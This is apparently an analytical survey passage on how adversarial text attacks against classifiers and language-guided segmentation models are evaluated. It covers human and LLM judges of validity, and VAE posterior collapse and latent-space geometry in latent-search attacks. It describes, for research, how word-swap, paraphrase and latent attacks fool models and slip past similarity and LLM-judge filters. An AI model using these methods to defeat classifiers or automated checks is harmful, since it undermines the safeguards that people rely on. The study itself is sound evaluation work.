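Perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well, is the easiest measure of fluency to compute. Rare names and technical terms raise perplexity even in good sentences, and a few strange strings can dominate an average. *Double Perturbation* (2021), a study of word-swap attacks, reports medians because some sentences had unreasonably large values. A bland sentence of common words scores well even if it is unrelated to the original.

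In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) checked altered texts with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that looks for specific mistakes using thousands of handwritten rules and statistics about unusual word sequences. It found more errors than in the original in 50% of the texts altered by the synonym attack of Jin and colleagues, and in 32% of those altered by the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. In 3,115 examples, the number of indefinite articles before plural words rose from 20 to 294. One film review changed from "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick".

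A grammar checker finds no error in "Gargantuan character interaction", which one attack produced from "Great character interaction". People are more likely to notice that something is wrong. When Morris and colleagues mixed real film reviews with reviews altered by Jin and colleagues' attack, judges correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some altered by nine word-based attacks. They identified 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer.

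### Measuring meaning

Many attacks check meaning by encoding both sentences and calculating the cosine similarity of their vectors. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) shows how this can fail. The Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice, gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. Replacing "good" with "tasty" gives 0.89, so any threshold that accepts "tasty" also accepts "bad".

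Herel and colleagues attribute this to training, because such encoders learn largely by predicting words or sentences from their context, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in the same contexts. Their own encoder averages the vectors of seven classifiers trained on labeled data, and it scores the "bad" pair at 0.63 and the "tasty" pair at 0.95. A latent search already depends on distances between sentence vectors, so checking its results with another sentence encoder may repeat the mistake.

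Human ratings depend on what raters are asked. Morris and colleagues argue that asking whether two texts are "similar" is misleading, because people may call them similar when only a few words differ. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average rating of 4.

Fluency and label preservation need separate checks, and the most direct way to check the label is to have people label the new text. In *Double Perturbation*, annotators labeled the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. Their label stayed the same for 85% of ordinary texts and for 71% of the texts that the attack had constructed. The 71% figure alone would make the attack look worse than it is, since about half of the changed labels would have occurred anyway.

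An entailment label depends on both the premise and the hypothesis. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), three reviewers checked 420 altered French inputs from several tasks, examining the relation between premise and hypothesis for entailment pairs. They agreed unanimously on 98.33% of the inputs, but the permitted edits were small surface changes that didn't add, delete or move whole words. Decoded sentences can differ from the original in many places at once, so reviewers would probably agree on them less often.

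### The 2018 pilot

Zhao and colleagues had people assess the fluency and similarity of their text adversaries, but did not have them assess the labels. They randomly chose 20 pairs of sentences, showed people the adversarial hypotheses found against two of the classifiers, and collected four responses to each question.

| Share of answers calling the new hypothesis | LSTM adversaries | TreeLSTM adversaries |
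|---|---|---|
| grammatical | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| similar to the original | 0.81 | 0.58 |

Each cell has 80 answers, from 20 pairs with four responses each, and the figures fit 69 and 62 positive answers for grammar and 65 and 46 for similarity. The seven-answer difference in grammar could easily be chance. The 19-answer difference in similarity is more likely to be real, and it also fits the finding that the more accurate classifier needed larger changes.

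The margins of error are wide because four people's ratings of the same sentence aren't independent. The margin for the 0.78 figure is about 0.09 if all 80 ratings are independent and about 0.18 if the four raters always agree. The pilot also didn't include ratings of the original sentences, and people might have called some of those ungrammatical too.

The raters had the premises, so they could have judged whether each new hypothesis followed from its premise, contradicted it or did neither. The question about similarity can't replace this judgment. Raters could reasonably disagree about whether "lost in a bed" is similar to "lost in the woods", and neither answer would show whether the classifier was wrong. Zhao and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and leave a more detailed one to future work.

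### How word swaps do on the same requirements

Human evaluations of word-substitution attacks have been more thorough, and many of the attacks that fool a model fail these evaluations. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes often produce words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning. One reason is that dictionary-based methods ignore which sense of a word the sentence uses.

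Morris and colleagues found average meaning-preservation scores of 3.28 for Jin and colleagues' attack and 2.70 for Alzantot and colleagues' attack, both well below 4. Yet when Alzantot and colleagues asked volunteers to label the altered film reviews, the labels usually matched the original sentiment. The two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly positive. Labels are easier to change in entailment, where changing one detail of the hypothesis can be enough.

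Morris and colleagues then tightened the rules of Jin and colleagues' attack. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between swapped words and 0.98 between whole texts, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. On short film reviews, the average meaning score rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. On SNLI, where they didn't collect human ratings, the success rate fell from 94.5% to 7.2%. Removing only the grammar check raised the SNLI success rate to 9.0%, while removing only the word-similarity rule raised it to 69.8%. Most of the original successes therefore depended on swapping words that were not close enough in meaning.

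Herel and colleagues estimated the damage more directly. They took 100 successful attacks from each of four datasets and had five people rate whether the original and altered texts had similar meanings, ignoring typos and grammar. These are the results for Jin and colleagues' attack with the Universal Sentence Encoder. The middle column is the last one divided by the first:

| Texts | Reported success | Successes that kept the meaning | Success after the human check |
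|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Hate speech tweets | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Film reviews | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |

A strict filter can also reject good adversarial examples. On film reviews, the tightened attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with the Universal Sentence Encoder as its filter. With Herel and colleagues' encoder, it succeeded 12.6% of the time, and people judged that about 94% of those successes kept the meaning. The low success rates under strict rules therefore don't show that the classifiers are robust.

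*Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) reports that as its decoder became more accurate, it became harder to search the latent space for sentences that differed from the input but kept its meaning. A decoder that reproduces its input accurately tends to return the original sentence.

### Language models as judges

A language model can answer the same questions as a human rater at a fraction of the cost, but small changes to its instructions make it stricter or more lenient. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of sentences from ten datasets. When asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", the model wrongly accepted 7.3% of the SNLI pairs, none of which were paraphrases, and wrongly rejected 9.0% of a set of simple, certain paraphrases. When asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it wrongly accepted 1.0% and wrongly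 rejected 34.7%.

The model made some basic mistakes. Under every wording, it classified "The boy looked up the answer" and "The boy looked the answer up" as non-paraphrases. It also labeled two sentences as paraphrases when one said that the threat didn't come from sleeper cells and the other said that they were the only significant threat. This was a small, compressed model, so larger ones may do better. The task is also difficult for people. A semantics expert and a student disagreed on 56 of 338 very similar pairs and couldn't settle 13 of them after discussion.

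*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested larger judges on edits that crowd workers had written to change what a review said about food or service. An edit passed only if both Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b accepted it. Of the edits that passed, 94% were correct according to human labels, compared with 83% of all the edits tested. However, the judges rejected half of the correct edits, partly because of fluency problems or other changes in meaning that the human labels didn't cover. They also often accepted minor changes of fact, which the rule deliberately tolerated, although in a segmentation query a minor fact may be the one that identifies the object.

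### SPARTA's judge

Zinkovich and colleagues use Qwen3-32B to score each paraphrase from 1 to 5 and accept only a 5. A second filter removes paraphrases that change the capitalization or final punctuation, and a third removes those whose cosine similarity to the original is below 0.825. The similarity filter is meant to catch riddles, which describe a thing instead of naming it. One attack replaced "the sauce" with a long description of a fairly fluid component that was neither the main ingredient nor the garnish, and the language models still accepted it.

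To test the judge, the researchers labeled 310 pairs of original and altered queries themselves. Precision is the share of paraphrases accepted by the judge that the researchers considered valid, and recall is the share of valid paraphrases that the judge accepted. F1 is a kind of average of the two that is high only when both are.

| Judge | Extra filters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
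| Qwen3-32B, simple prompt | no | 0.480 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| Qwen3-32B, scale and examples | no | 0.530 | 0.946 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-32B, scale and examples (chosen) | yes | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, simple prompt | yes | 0.798 | 0.604 | 0.687 |

These figures fit a sample with 111 valid pairs, where the chosen judge accepted 94 of the valid pairs and 46 invalid ones. About a third of the pairs it accepted were therefore invalid. Nemotron would have accepted fewer bad paraphrases, but Zinkovich and colleagues chose the judge with the highest F1.

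At the 10% threshold, SPARTA's average success rates were 38.8% on LLM-Seg40K and 32.3% on ReasonSeg. These rates would fall to about 26% and 22% if the judge's precision applied exactly to those successes and no other valid paraphrase could replace a rejected one.

The true figures could be higher. The sample included 60 rewrites more than twice as long as the original, because PAIR often produced such rewrites and the judge had trouble judging them. Precision also depends on how many of the candidates are valid. If the judge's error rates on valid and invalid pairs stayed the same, precision would be 85% if 60% of the candidates were valid and 48% if 20% were. Zinkovich and colleagues don't report precision for each attack, so SPARTA's could be well above or below 0.671. The judge also rejects about 15% of valid paraphrases, some of which could have been successful attacks.

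Other factors could make the true figures lower. The researchers chose the prompt and the similarity threshold using the same 310 pairs, so the judge may do worse on new ones. Picking the most damaging accepted paraphrase also favors invalid ones, because a sentence that asks about a different object should make the mask wrong. In the sample, the judge accepted 23% of the invalid pairs. If a query produced ten invalid candidates like these and the judge's errors were independent, the judge would have a 93% chance of accepting at least one. Errors on near-identical sentences are surely related, which lowers that figure, but SPARTA can submit up to 100 sentences for each query.

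The choice of judge also affects the comparison between attacks, because Qwen3-32B, the judge, writes the paraphrases for two of SPARTA's rivals. If it gives higher scores to its own style, SPARTA's lead is larger than it appears. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) keeps human annotators in a similar role because labels from another model would only measure whether two models agree.

Fluency is a smaller problem for SPARTA, though Zinkovich and colleagues admit that some of its paraphrases may seem unnatural to users. Their judge's instructions cover grammar and meaning, and a query can meet both requirements without being something a person would type.

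People could check the success rates directly by reading the paraphrases counted as successes. With 300 queries from each dataset and six targets, SPARTA has about 1,300 successes at the 10% threshold. A few annotators could read that many sentences without being told which attack produced each one.

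## What happens to the search when the decoder ignores the latent vector?

A latent search can find new sentences only if moving the latent vector changes the text. Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) sometimes results in a decoder that produces the same text whatever the vector is, a failure called posterior collapse. *AdvExpander* and the attack of Ren and colleagues both generate text with VAEs, so this failure could affect both attacks.

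### What a VAE optimizes

The distribution that a VAE's encoder outputs for a sentence x is a Gaussian, written q(z | x), with a mean μ and a spread σ for each coordinate. The decoder receives a vector z drawn from it. The prior p(z) is usually a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and spread 1 in every coordinate. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, adapted this design to sentences, using LSTMs for both the encoder and the decoder. Training tries to maximize

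average of log p(x | z) − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is higher when the decoder makes the original sentence more probable. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the sentence's distribution is from the prior, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Each coordinate contributes

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

A coordinate with μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 adds about 0.82 nats to the KL term, while one with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing. A coordinate that has μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every sentence is pure noise.

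The KL term penalizes any information the encoder puts in z, so encoding information lowers the total loss only if it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty. Without this term, the encoder would shrink its spreads to almost nothing, and the VAE would become an ordinary autoencoder.

The decoder often ignores the latent vector z because it is autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each word from the words before it. After "The man is walking his", the word "dog" is likely with or without z. If the decoder could model the language perfectly without z, using z would bring no net gain in training. A vector that carries two nats of information would improve reconstruction by at most two nats on average, and it would add at least two nats to the KL penalty.

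Real decoders are imperfect, so z can improve their predictions, but patterns among neighboring words are easier to learn than how to use z. In nearly all of Bowman and colleagues' straightforward training runs, the encoder's output matched the prior for every sentence and the KL term fell to zero. The decoder then worked as an ordinary language model.

### An information budget

The KL term also limits how much z can reveal about a sentence. For a dataset of N sentences, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization*, use the identity

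average KL = I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much z reveals about which sentence it came from. It can't exceed log N, where N is the number of sentences. The average KL equals I(x; z) plus the divergence between q(z), the mixture of all the sentences' distributions, and the prior. That divergence is never negative, so the average KL is an upper limit on the information in z.

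With an average KL of 2 nats, z can distinguish about seven equally likely sentences, because e² is about 7.4. Distinguishing 10,000 takes ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. If the encoder divided 10,000 sentences evenly, 2 nats would sort them into about seven groups of 1,400. The encoder could instead concentrate the information on a few sentences, but by Fano's inequality z would still identify the right sentence at most 28% of the time.

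With an ordinary decoder, Bowman and colleagues' VAE used two nats of information from the latent vector z on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Their comparable language model had an average loss of about 100 nats per sentence. By that measure, z could supply only about 2% of the information needed to specify a sentence, and the decoder had to supply the rest.

The limit applies to vectors drawn from q(z | x). A search might instead start from the mean μ, which could carry more information in differences smaller than the noise. But training on noisy vectors would have done little to make the decoder respond to such small differences.

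### Searching a collapsed space

After a complete collapse, p(x | z) is the same for every z, so greedy decoding produces the same sentence from every vector. The result of the search then depends only on whether the target labels that sentence differently from the original. Suppose the sentence is "The food was good." and the target labels it positive. If the original review is negative, the search returns this sentence from the first shell, at a distance below 0.01. If the original is positive, no vector can change the target's label, and the simple search never ends.

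A better search algorithm wouldn't help. The gradient with respect to z is zero everywhere, and SPARTA couldn't use rewards to choose a direction because all its samples would get the same one.

Random sampling in the decoder makes the problem harder to notice because the sentences still change, even though z has no effect on them. Suppose one in 1,000 sentences from the decoder changes the target's output, regardless of z. With 100 samples per shell and shells 0.01 wide, the search needs about 10.5 shells on average and returns a Δz of about 0.1. With 200 samples per shell, it returns about half that. The distance depends on the search settings and on how often the decoder produces such a sentence, so it does not measure how close the original is to an adversary.

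A simple test of whether the decoder ignores the latent vector z is to greedily decode vectors from across the prior and compare the sentences. Bowman and colleagues did this with VAEs trained on books. A model with very little information in z produced "no," he said and "thank you," he said. One that relied more on z produced "she put her hand on his shoulder and followed him to the door."

The word-swap test used on the ARAE can be misleading when the decoder ignores the latent vector. Li, He and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with several models on SNLI in *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text*. A plain VAE's loss on the original sentence was 33.10 after one swap and 33.12 after four, while a plain autoencoder's rose from 26.05 to 63.07. The VAE seems very robust to scrambled input only because its decoder ignores that input.

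### Partial collapse

Collapse is often incomplete, leaving z in control of some features while the decoder chooses the rest. Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, shows this with artificial sequences of 64 underscores. Each contains a block of eight identical letters at a random position, and about one character in 16 becomes an exclamation mark. A two-character prompt gives the letter. Fleuret varied how much information per token the model could put in z without a penalty. If every character is a token, the totals are:

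| Free information per token | Total per sequence | What z determined |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | about 1 bit | Nothing noticeable |
| 1/8 bit | about 8 bits | Position of the block |
| 1 bit | 66 bits | Position and exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 528 bits | The whole sequence |

These results fit the information budget. Specifying which of the 57 possible positions the block occupies takes about 5.8 bits, and the exclamation marks take about 22 more. With 8 bits per token, the encoder copied the whole sequence into z, and the model could no longer generate correct sequences from random vectors.

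Greedy decoding from the second model would move the block but probably never write an exclamation mark, because an underscore is usually more likely. Something similar can happen with real sentences. If z determines only the length and topic, the decoder fills in its most predictable wording, and the search never tests the target on anything unusual. One of Bowman and colleagues' VAEs turned "we looked out at the setting sun" into "they were laughing at the same time", which has the same number of words but a different meaning, so a search starting there would not start from the original sentence.

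Some coordinates can also collapse while others stay active. *λ-VAE* (2026) explains that the KL term pushes coordinates with little signal towards the prior's spread and leaves those with a strong signal active. If only four of 32 coordinates affect the decoder, a random step of length 1 moves z by only about 0.35 in those four, so the measured Δz is nearly three times as large as the useful movement. This makes distances hard to compare across generators, though distances for two classifiers attacked through the same generator remain comparable.

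### How well the remedies work

Bowman and colleagues tried two remedies. KL annealing starts the weight of the KL term at zero and gradually raises it to one, so the encoder can learn to put information into z before the term penalizes it. Word dropout replaces some of the decoder's previous words with an "unknown" marker during training, which makes z more useful to the decoder. When the decoder received no previous words, the KL term was 15 nats instead of 2, and the VAE had a lower total loss than a language model with the same restriction (125 compared with 135). But the output was barely English, with samples such as "i i hear some of of of", so a search for natural adversaries needs a stronger decoder.

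He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, train the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update. They end this extra training when the information in the latent vector z stops increasing, usually within five passes through the data, but *A Batch Normalized Inference Network Keeps the KL Vanishing Away* (2020) argues that the method takes too much time. Another method, cyclical annealing, raises the KL weight repeatedly instead of once.

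Another method, free bits, removes the benefit of lowering the KL below a chosen threshold, either for the whole vector or for each coordinate. Li and colleagues combine the per-coordinate version with an encoder that they first train as part of a plain autoencoder. They also tested the other methods. The BLEU scores in this table are for greedy reconstructions of SNLI sentences, and the other figures are for the Penn Treebank:

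| Training | KL (nats) | Active coordinates (of 32) | Reconstruction loss | BLEU on SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | – | 32 | 70.36 | 60.80 |
| Plain VAE | 0.00 | 0 | 101.27 | 1.82 |
| KL annealing | 0.00 | 0 | 101.28 | 2.51 |
| Cyclical annealing | 1.37 | 5 | 101.85 | 4.39 |
| Extra encoder training | 0.93 | 4 | 100.26 | 2.95 |
| Free bits, whole vector | 7.05 | 4 | 95.63 | 8.07 |
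| Pretrained encoder + free bits | 4.99 | 32 | 96.91 | 8.62 |

Annealing alone had no effect on the Penn Treebank. Bowman and colleagues' figure of 2 nats may look better partly because they also used word dropout and considered only settings where z carried a meaningful amount of information.

A positive KL doesn't guarantee that the decoder uses the information. With per-coordinate free bits but no pretraining, one model had a KL of 6.74, but its reconstruction loss was just 2.3 nats lower than the collapsed VAE's. With pretraining and a higher threshold, the KL was 10.95 and the reconstruction loss was 8.7 nats lower. Counting active coordinates is even less informative. A coordinate counts as active even if its mean varies only slightly from sentence to sentence, and the 32 active coordinates in the last row have an average KL of only 0.16 nats.

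Li and colleagues' method makes a better language model than the plain VAE, with a perplexity as low as 96.17 compared with 101.39. But a BLEU score of 8.62 is very low for a search that needs to start from a particular sentence, because most starting sentences would already change when decoded. Zhang and colleagues add that methods that prevent collapse tend to create latent holes, because the encoded sentences no longer fill the prior.

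### Why does collapse happen?

He and colleagues argue that collapse happens because the encoder learns too slowly. They trained a VAE with a single latent coordinate and tracked 500 artificial sequences during training. For each sequence, they compared the encoder's mean with the mean implied by the decoder, which they calculated using Bayes' rule. Both means began near zero. The decoder then started to associate different sequences with different values of the coordinate, but the encoder's means barely moved. The encoder's vectors therefore carried no useful information, and the decoder gradually lost the association. With extra encoder training, the two means moved together and the model didn't collapse. He and colleagues describe collapse as a local optimum, a state that small changes can't improve even though a better solution exists.

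If the VAE collapsed only because its encoder learned too slowly, pretraining the encoder should help. Li and colleagues tried this, but the VAE collapsed as soon as they began training with the full objective. They conclude that the objective itself pushes the model towards collapse. However, they appear to have started the decoder from random weights, so it would not yet have associated any sentence with a particular vector, and the encoder would have had nothing to match. Slow learning by the encoder could therefore still be part of the cause.

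Zhang and colleagues also blame the objective. Because the KL term applies to each sentence separately, it penalizes the information in z as well as any mismatch between the encoded sentences and the prior. They replace the KL term with a penalty on the mismatch alone. Results for VAEs with Gaussian outputs, which don't model text, also suggest that the objective matters. *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) derives a threshold for collapse from the decoder's variance and the variation in the data, without reference to how fast the encoder learns.

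A third account is non-identifiability, meaning the data can't determine the latent vector. If a decoder gives each sentence the same probability for every z, reading a sentence provides no evidence about its vector. The correct posterior is then the prior, by Bayes' rule, so a collapsed model can't recover through better encoding alone. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) therefore prefers the name "latent variable collapse". Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, call identifiability the key to avoiding collapse, although they tested their method on images. Non-identifiability doesn't explain why training produces such a decoder, which could be due to slow learning, the objective or both.

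### Why an ARAE avoids this failure

An ARAE's encoder gives each sentence a single code, apart from the noise added early in training, and the ARAE objective has no KL term. In Zhang and colleagues' identity, the Wasserstein term penalizes a mismatch between the distributions of encoded and generated codes, but not the information in each code. Giving every sentence its own code therefore adds no penalty, as long as the overall distribution of codes matches the generator's. SONAR has no KL term either.

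The word-swap test supports this. A single swap nearly doubled the ARAE's loss but hardly changed the collapsed VAE's, so the ARAE's decoder was using the code.

The GAN may suffer mode collapse instead. The symptom would be much the same, with the same few sentences appearing wherever the search moved. To distinguish this from a decoder that ignores the latent vector, one can decode the encoder's codes directly. If these reproduce the original sentences while the generator's codes keep giving the same few, the failure is in the generator.

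### VAEs built on language models

Larger language models are stronger decoders, so they might ignore z even more. Fleuret describes Optimus, a 2020 model that joined BERT as the encoder to GPT-2 as the decoder and used free bits to prevent collapse. In *LangVAE and LangSpace* (2025), Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues built VAEs on newer decoders with up to 7 billion parameters. Their design can leave the language models unchanged and train only the layers that connect them to z. This may discourage collapse, because the decoder can't lower its loss by learning the training text without using z.

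Carvalho and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12,496 explanatory sentences, using cyclical annealing and a KL threshold. Reconstruction depended heavily on which encoder and decoder they paired. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, BERT with GPT-2 scored 0.76 and BERT with Mistral 7B scored 0.81, but Flan-T5 with GPT-2 scored only 0.11. Giving the encoder labels for who did what in each sentence raised the Flan-T5 pair's score to 0.81. With these labels, the smallest pair, BERT and GPT-2, reached the best score, 0.84. The test set had only 200 sentences, some of them from the training data, so these scores may not carry over to unfamiliar text. The published results don't include KL values, so the low scores could reflect collapse or some other training problem.

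In Fleuret's own models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, z is a series of random choices, one per token. Raising the free information to up to 2 bits (1.4 nats) per token changed the loss by only about 0.01 out of roughly 2, so the decoder apparently made little use of it when predicting words. At 4 bits, the encoder passed the tokens themselves through z, and performance on other tasks collapsed.

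Teams also disagree about how little information counts as collapse. *Latent-Autoregressive GP-VAE Language Model* (2025) describes a drop to about 3 nats per token as partial collapse, while Bowman and colleagues' VAE used 2 nats for a whole sentence.

Partial collapse can also happen without an autoregressive decoder. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) compresses every four tokens into a vector of 128 numbers, and its decoder recovers all four from that vector without seeing any previous tokens. With an ordinary KL term, even at a very small weight, 71 of the 128 coordinates still collapsed. Many were probably unnecessary, since a plain autoencoder with ten coordinates had recovered over 99.9% of the tokens.

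Free bits prevented the collapse. The final version still recovers over 99.9% of tokens when noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3 is added to every coordinate. That noise level implies a KL of at least 96 nats, about twice what is needed to specify any four tokens from a typical vocabulary. A search would therefore have far more information to use than in the older sentence VAEs, but each vector covers only four tokens, so rewording a whole sentence would require moving several vectors together.

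## Why can a small latent step change the meaning?

Zhao and colleagues decoded sentences near "A man playing an electric guitar on stage". In one, the man is playing an accordion, and in another he is "playing with an elephant". The team describes its decoded sentences as grammatical and close in meaning to the original. It doesn't give the length of each step, so the elephant sentence may be no further from the original in latent space than the accordion sentence.

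### Cells and borders

Greedy decoding divides the latent space into cells, and all the vectors in a cell produce the same sentence. No vector produces something halfway between a guitar and an accordion. Zhao and colleagues don't state their decoding rule, but any deterministic rule divides the space this way.

A real decoder's borders lie wherever two candidate words have equal scores. Its cells have no centers, unlike those on the six-sentence map. Suppose the decoder has written "A man is playing an" and scores "acoustic" 0.2 higher than "accordion". If the gap shrinks by 4 for each unit of distance in the steepest direction, a step of 0.2/4 = 0.05 in that direction closes it, and a slightly longer step makes the decoder write "accordion".

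The decoder's probabilities hardly change during this step. If no other word is close, a lead of 0.2 gives "acoustic" about 55% and "accordion" about 45%. A step of 0.1 reverses these percentages, so a shift of about ten percentage points is enough to replace one instrument with another.

A random step in 100 dimensions typically moves only about a tenth of its length towards "accordion", so it would need to be about 0.5 long to cover the same 0.05. If the border were flat and the only one nearby, the search by Zhao and colleagues, with 100 samples per shell, would usually cross it at a distance of about 0.18. That is less than the average distance of 0.26 for their most accurate text classifier.

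A real sentence has many borders around it, because the decoder could choose other words at each position. If there are 50 borders, each 0.05 away in its own direction, a random step of length 0.25 has about a 2% chance of crossing any particular border. If the borders are independent, the step has about a 68% chance of crossing at least one. Most samples at that distance would then decode to a new sentence, even though the decoder's scores change smoothly.

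### How one word changes the rest

The decoder receives its own earlier words as input, so changing one word can affect all the later ones. For example, "guitar" is the obvious next word after "acoustic", but the sentence can end after "accordion".

The elephant could have appeared in the same way. "A man is playing an elephant" is an unlikely sentence, but once the decoder has written "with" after "playing", the next words can name a toy, an animal or a device. A tiny change in the score of "with" can therefore make many endings likely that were very unlikely before. The latent vector and the new opening words then both influence which ending the decoder chooses.

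Training doesn't penalize a wrong word for its effect on later words. The decoder usually receives the correct previous words at every position, and the reconstruction loss adds up the errors, so a wrong word counts only once. During a search, a wrong word may alter everything that follows.

The loss also doesn't weight words by how much they matter to the meaning. If the decoder gives a word a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, the loss rises by ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. The increase is the same whether the word is "not", "three" or "the". Dropping the "not" from "The man is not lost" therefore adds no more to the loss than dropping an article, although it reverses the meaning.

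A paraphrase can produce a much higher reconstruction loss than a one-word change that reverses the meaning. A decoder that should reproduce "The man is lost in the woods" but favors "Someone has gone astray among the trees" gets almost every word wrong. Training an encoder and decoder only on this loss therefore rewards separating these two sentences more than separating "The man is lost" from "The man is not lost". For the second pair, the vectors only need to differ enough to change one choice of word. The loss that OmniSONAR adds for near misses works against this imbalance.

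### Distance depends on the coordinates

A latent distance also depends on how the model happens to arrange its space. If we multiplied every latent vector by ten and had the decoder first divide by ten, the model would produce the same sentences, but every distance would be ten times as large.

A fixed Gaussian prior rules out that change because it sets the scale of the coordinates, but it allows others. For example, two points in a two-dimensional space that lie in the same direction from the origin, at distances of 1 and 1.1, are 0.1 apart. If we twist the space around the origin, rotating points by an extra half turn for every 0.1 of distance from it, the two points end up on opposite sides of the origin, 2.1 apart. The twist leaves a standard Gaussian unchanged because it only rotates each circle around the origin. A generator that first undid the twist would therefore produce the same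 sentences with the same probabilities.

Training is unlikely to produce such an extreme twist, but a GAN's loss doesn't prevent milder ones. A VAE limits them somewhat, because its encoder has to represent each sentence as a Gaussian distribution, and a strong twist would make that distribution non-Gaussian.

Another way to measure a step is by how much it changes the decoder's output. Keep the previous words fixed, and let h(z) be the list of scores that the decoder gives to the candidates for the next word. The Jacobian J(z) is a matrix of slopes, which record how fast each score changes with each latent coordinate. For a small step δ,

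h(z + δ) ≈ h(z) + Jδ,

so the squared size of the change in the scores is

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ.

The matrix M(z) = JᵀJ is the metric that the decoder induces on the latent space. It gives every small step a length, which can depend on the step's direction and starting point. The length of a path is the sum of these lengths along it, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them.

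Suppose moving along one coordinate changes the scores by 4 per unit, moving along another changes them by 0.5 per unit, and the two changes don't overlap. Measured by the change in scores, a step of 0.1 has a length of 0.4 along the first coordinate and 0.05 along the second, although its Euclidean length is the same in both cases. The score-based lengths don't depend on our choice of coordinates. If we stretch a coordinate by a factor of ten, δ becomes ten times as large along it and the slope becomes a tenth as large, so Jδ stays the same.

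For text, h has to be a list of scores or probabilities, because the slope of the decoded sentence itself is zero inside a cell and undefined at a border. The resulting metric doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates, but it measures only how quickly the scores are changing, not whether the next word is about to switch. It also treats a change in the score of "not" the same as an equal change in the score of "the", so it doesn't measure how much the meaning changes.

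*Latent Space Cartography* (2019) proposes measures for rescaling local distances, but the computation needed to map these distortions across a whole latent space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with ten points along each coordinate of the 100-dimensional space that Zhao and colleagues searched would have 10¹⁰⁰ points. The measures also don't include direction, so they can't distinguish a sensitive coordinate from an insensitive one at the same point.

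### Why a latent space might have holes

Some jumps are larger than replacing one instrument with another. Researchers call the places where these larger jumps happen "latent holes", although they disagree about exactly what a hole is.

One explanation comes from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending but not tearing. Photographs of an object turning through a full circle form a ring, because the last view looks like the first. An encoder that places them along a line has to cut the ring, which puts two almost identical views at opposite ends. An encoder that places them on a flat disc can keep the ring whole, but this leaves a gap in the middle where no photograph is encoded and a Gaussian prior still assigns probability.

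*Explorations in Homeomorphic Variational Auto-Encoding* (Falorsi, de Haan and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on rotations in three dimensions. It compared autoencoders with differently shaped latent spaces, trained on artificial data. Only one of the six designs got a discontinuity score of 0, meaning no discontinuities. Its latent space had the same shape as the set of rotations, and its encoder could cover that shape without tearing it. The other five designs, including one with an ordinary Gaussian space, scored at least 0.99.

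*Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them* (2023) describes a test by Falorsi and colleagues for whether an encoder is discontinuous. For each pair of neighboring points on a path through the data, the test divides the distance between their latent vectors by the distance between the points themselves. The encoder counts as discontinuous if the largest ratio exceeds a chosen multiple of a high percentile of all the ratios. The experiments used rotations and images of a colored cube. Sentences may have no comparable ring structure, so the argument shows how holes can arise but not that text must have them.

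### Empty regions between sentences

Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019), in *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, looked for holes in the aggregated posterior q(z), the distribution of a VAE's encoded sentences. The decoder trains only on vectors drawn from q(z), so it gets almost no training where q(z) is very low. Xu and colleagues call these regions vacant and argue that the decoder may fail there.

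They trained a VAE with 80 latent coordinates on Yelp restaurant reviews and found one coordinate that predicted a review's sentiment about 75% of the time. They then moved each review along this coordinate to reverse its sentiment. They scored a vector by its negative log-likelihood,

−log q(z) = −log [(1/M) Σ q(z | xₜ)],

where the sum covers the M training sentences. A high score means that the vector is far from where training sentences usually lie. Across 1,000 test reviews, the scores rose after the move, and longer moves raised them more. The decoded text also lost its connection with the original:

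| Change | Sentiment changed | Word overlap with the original (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| Two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| To the most extreme training value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
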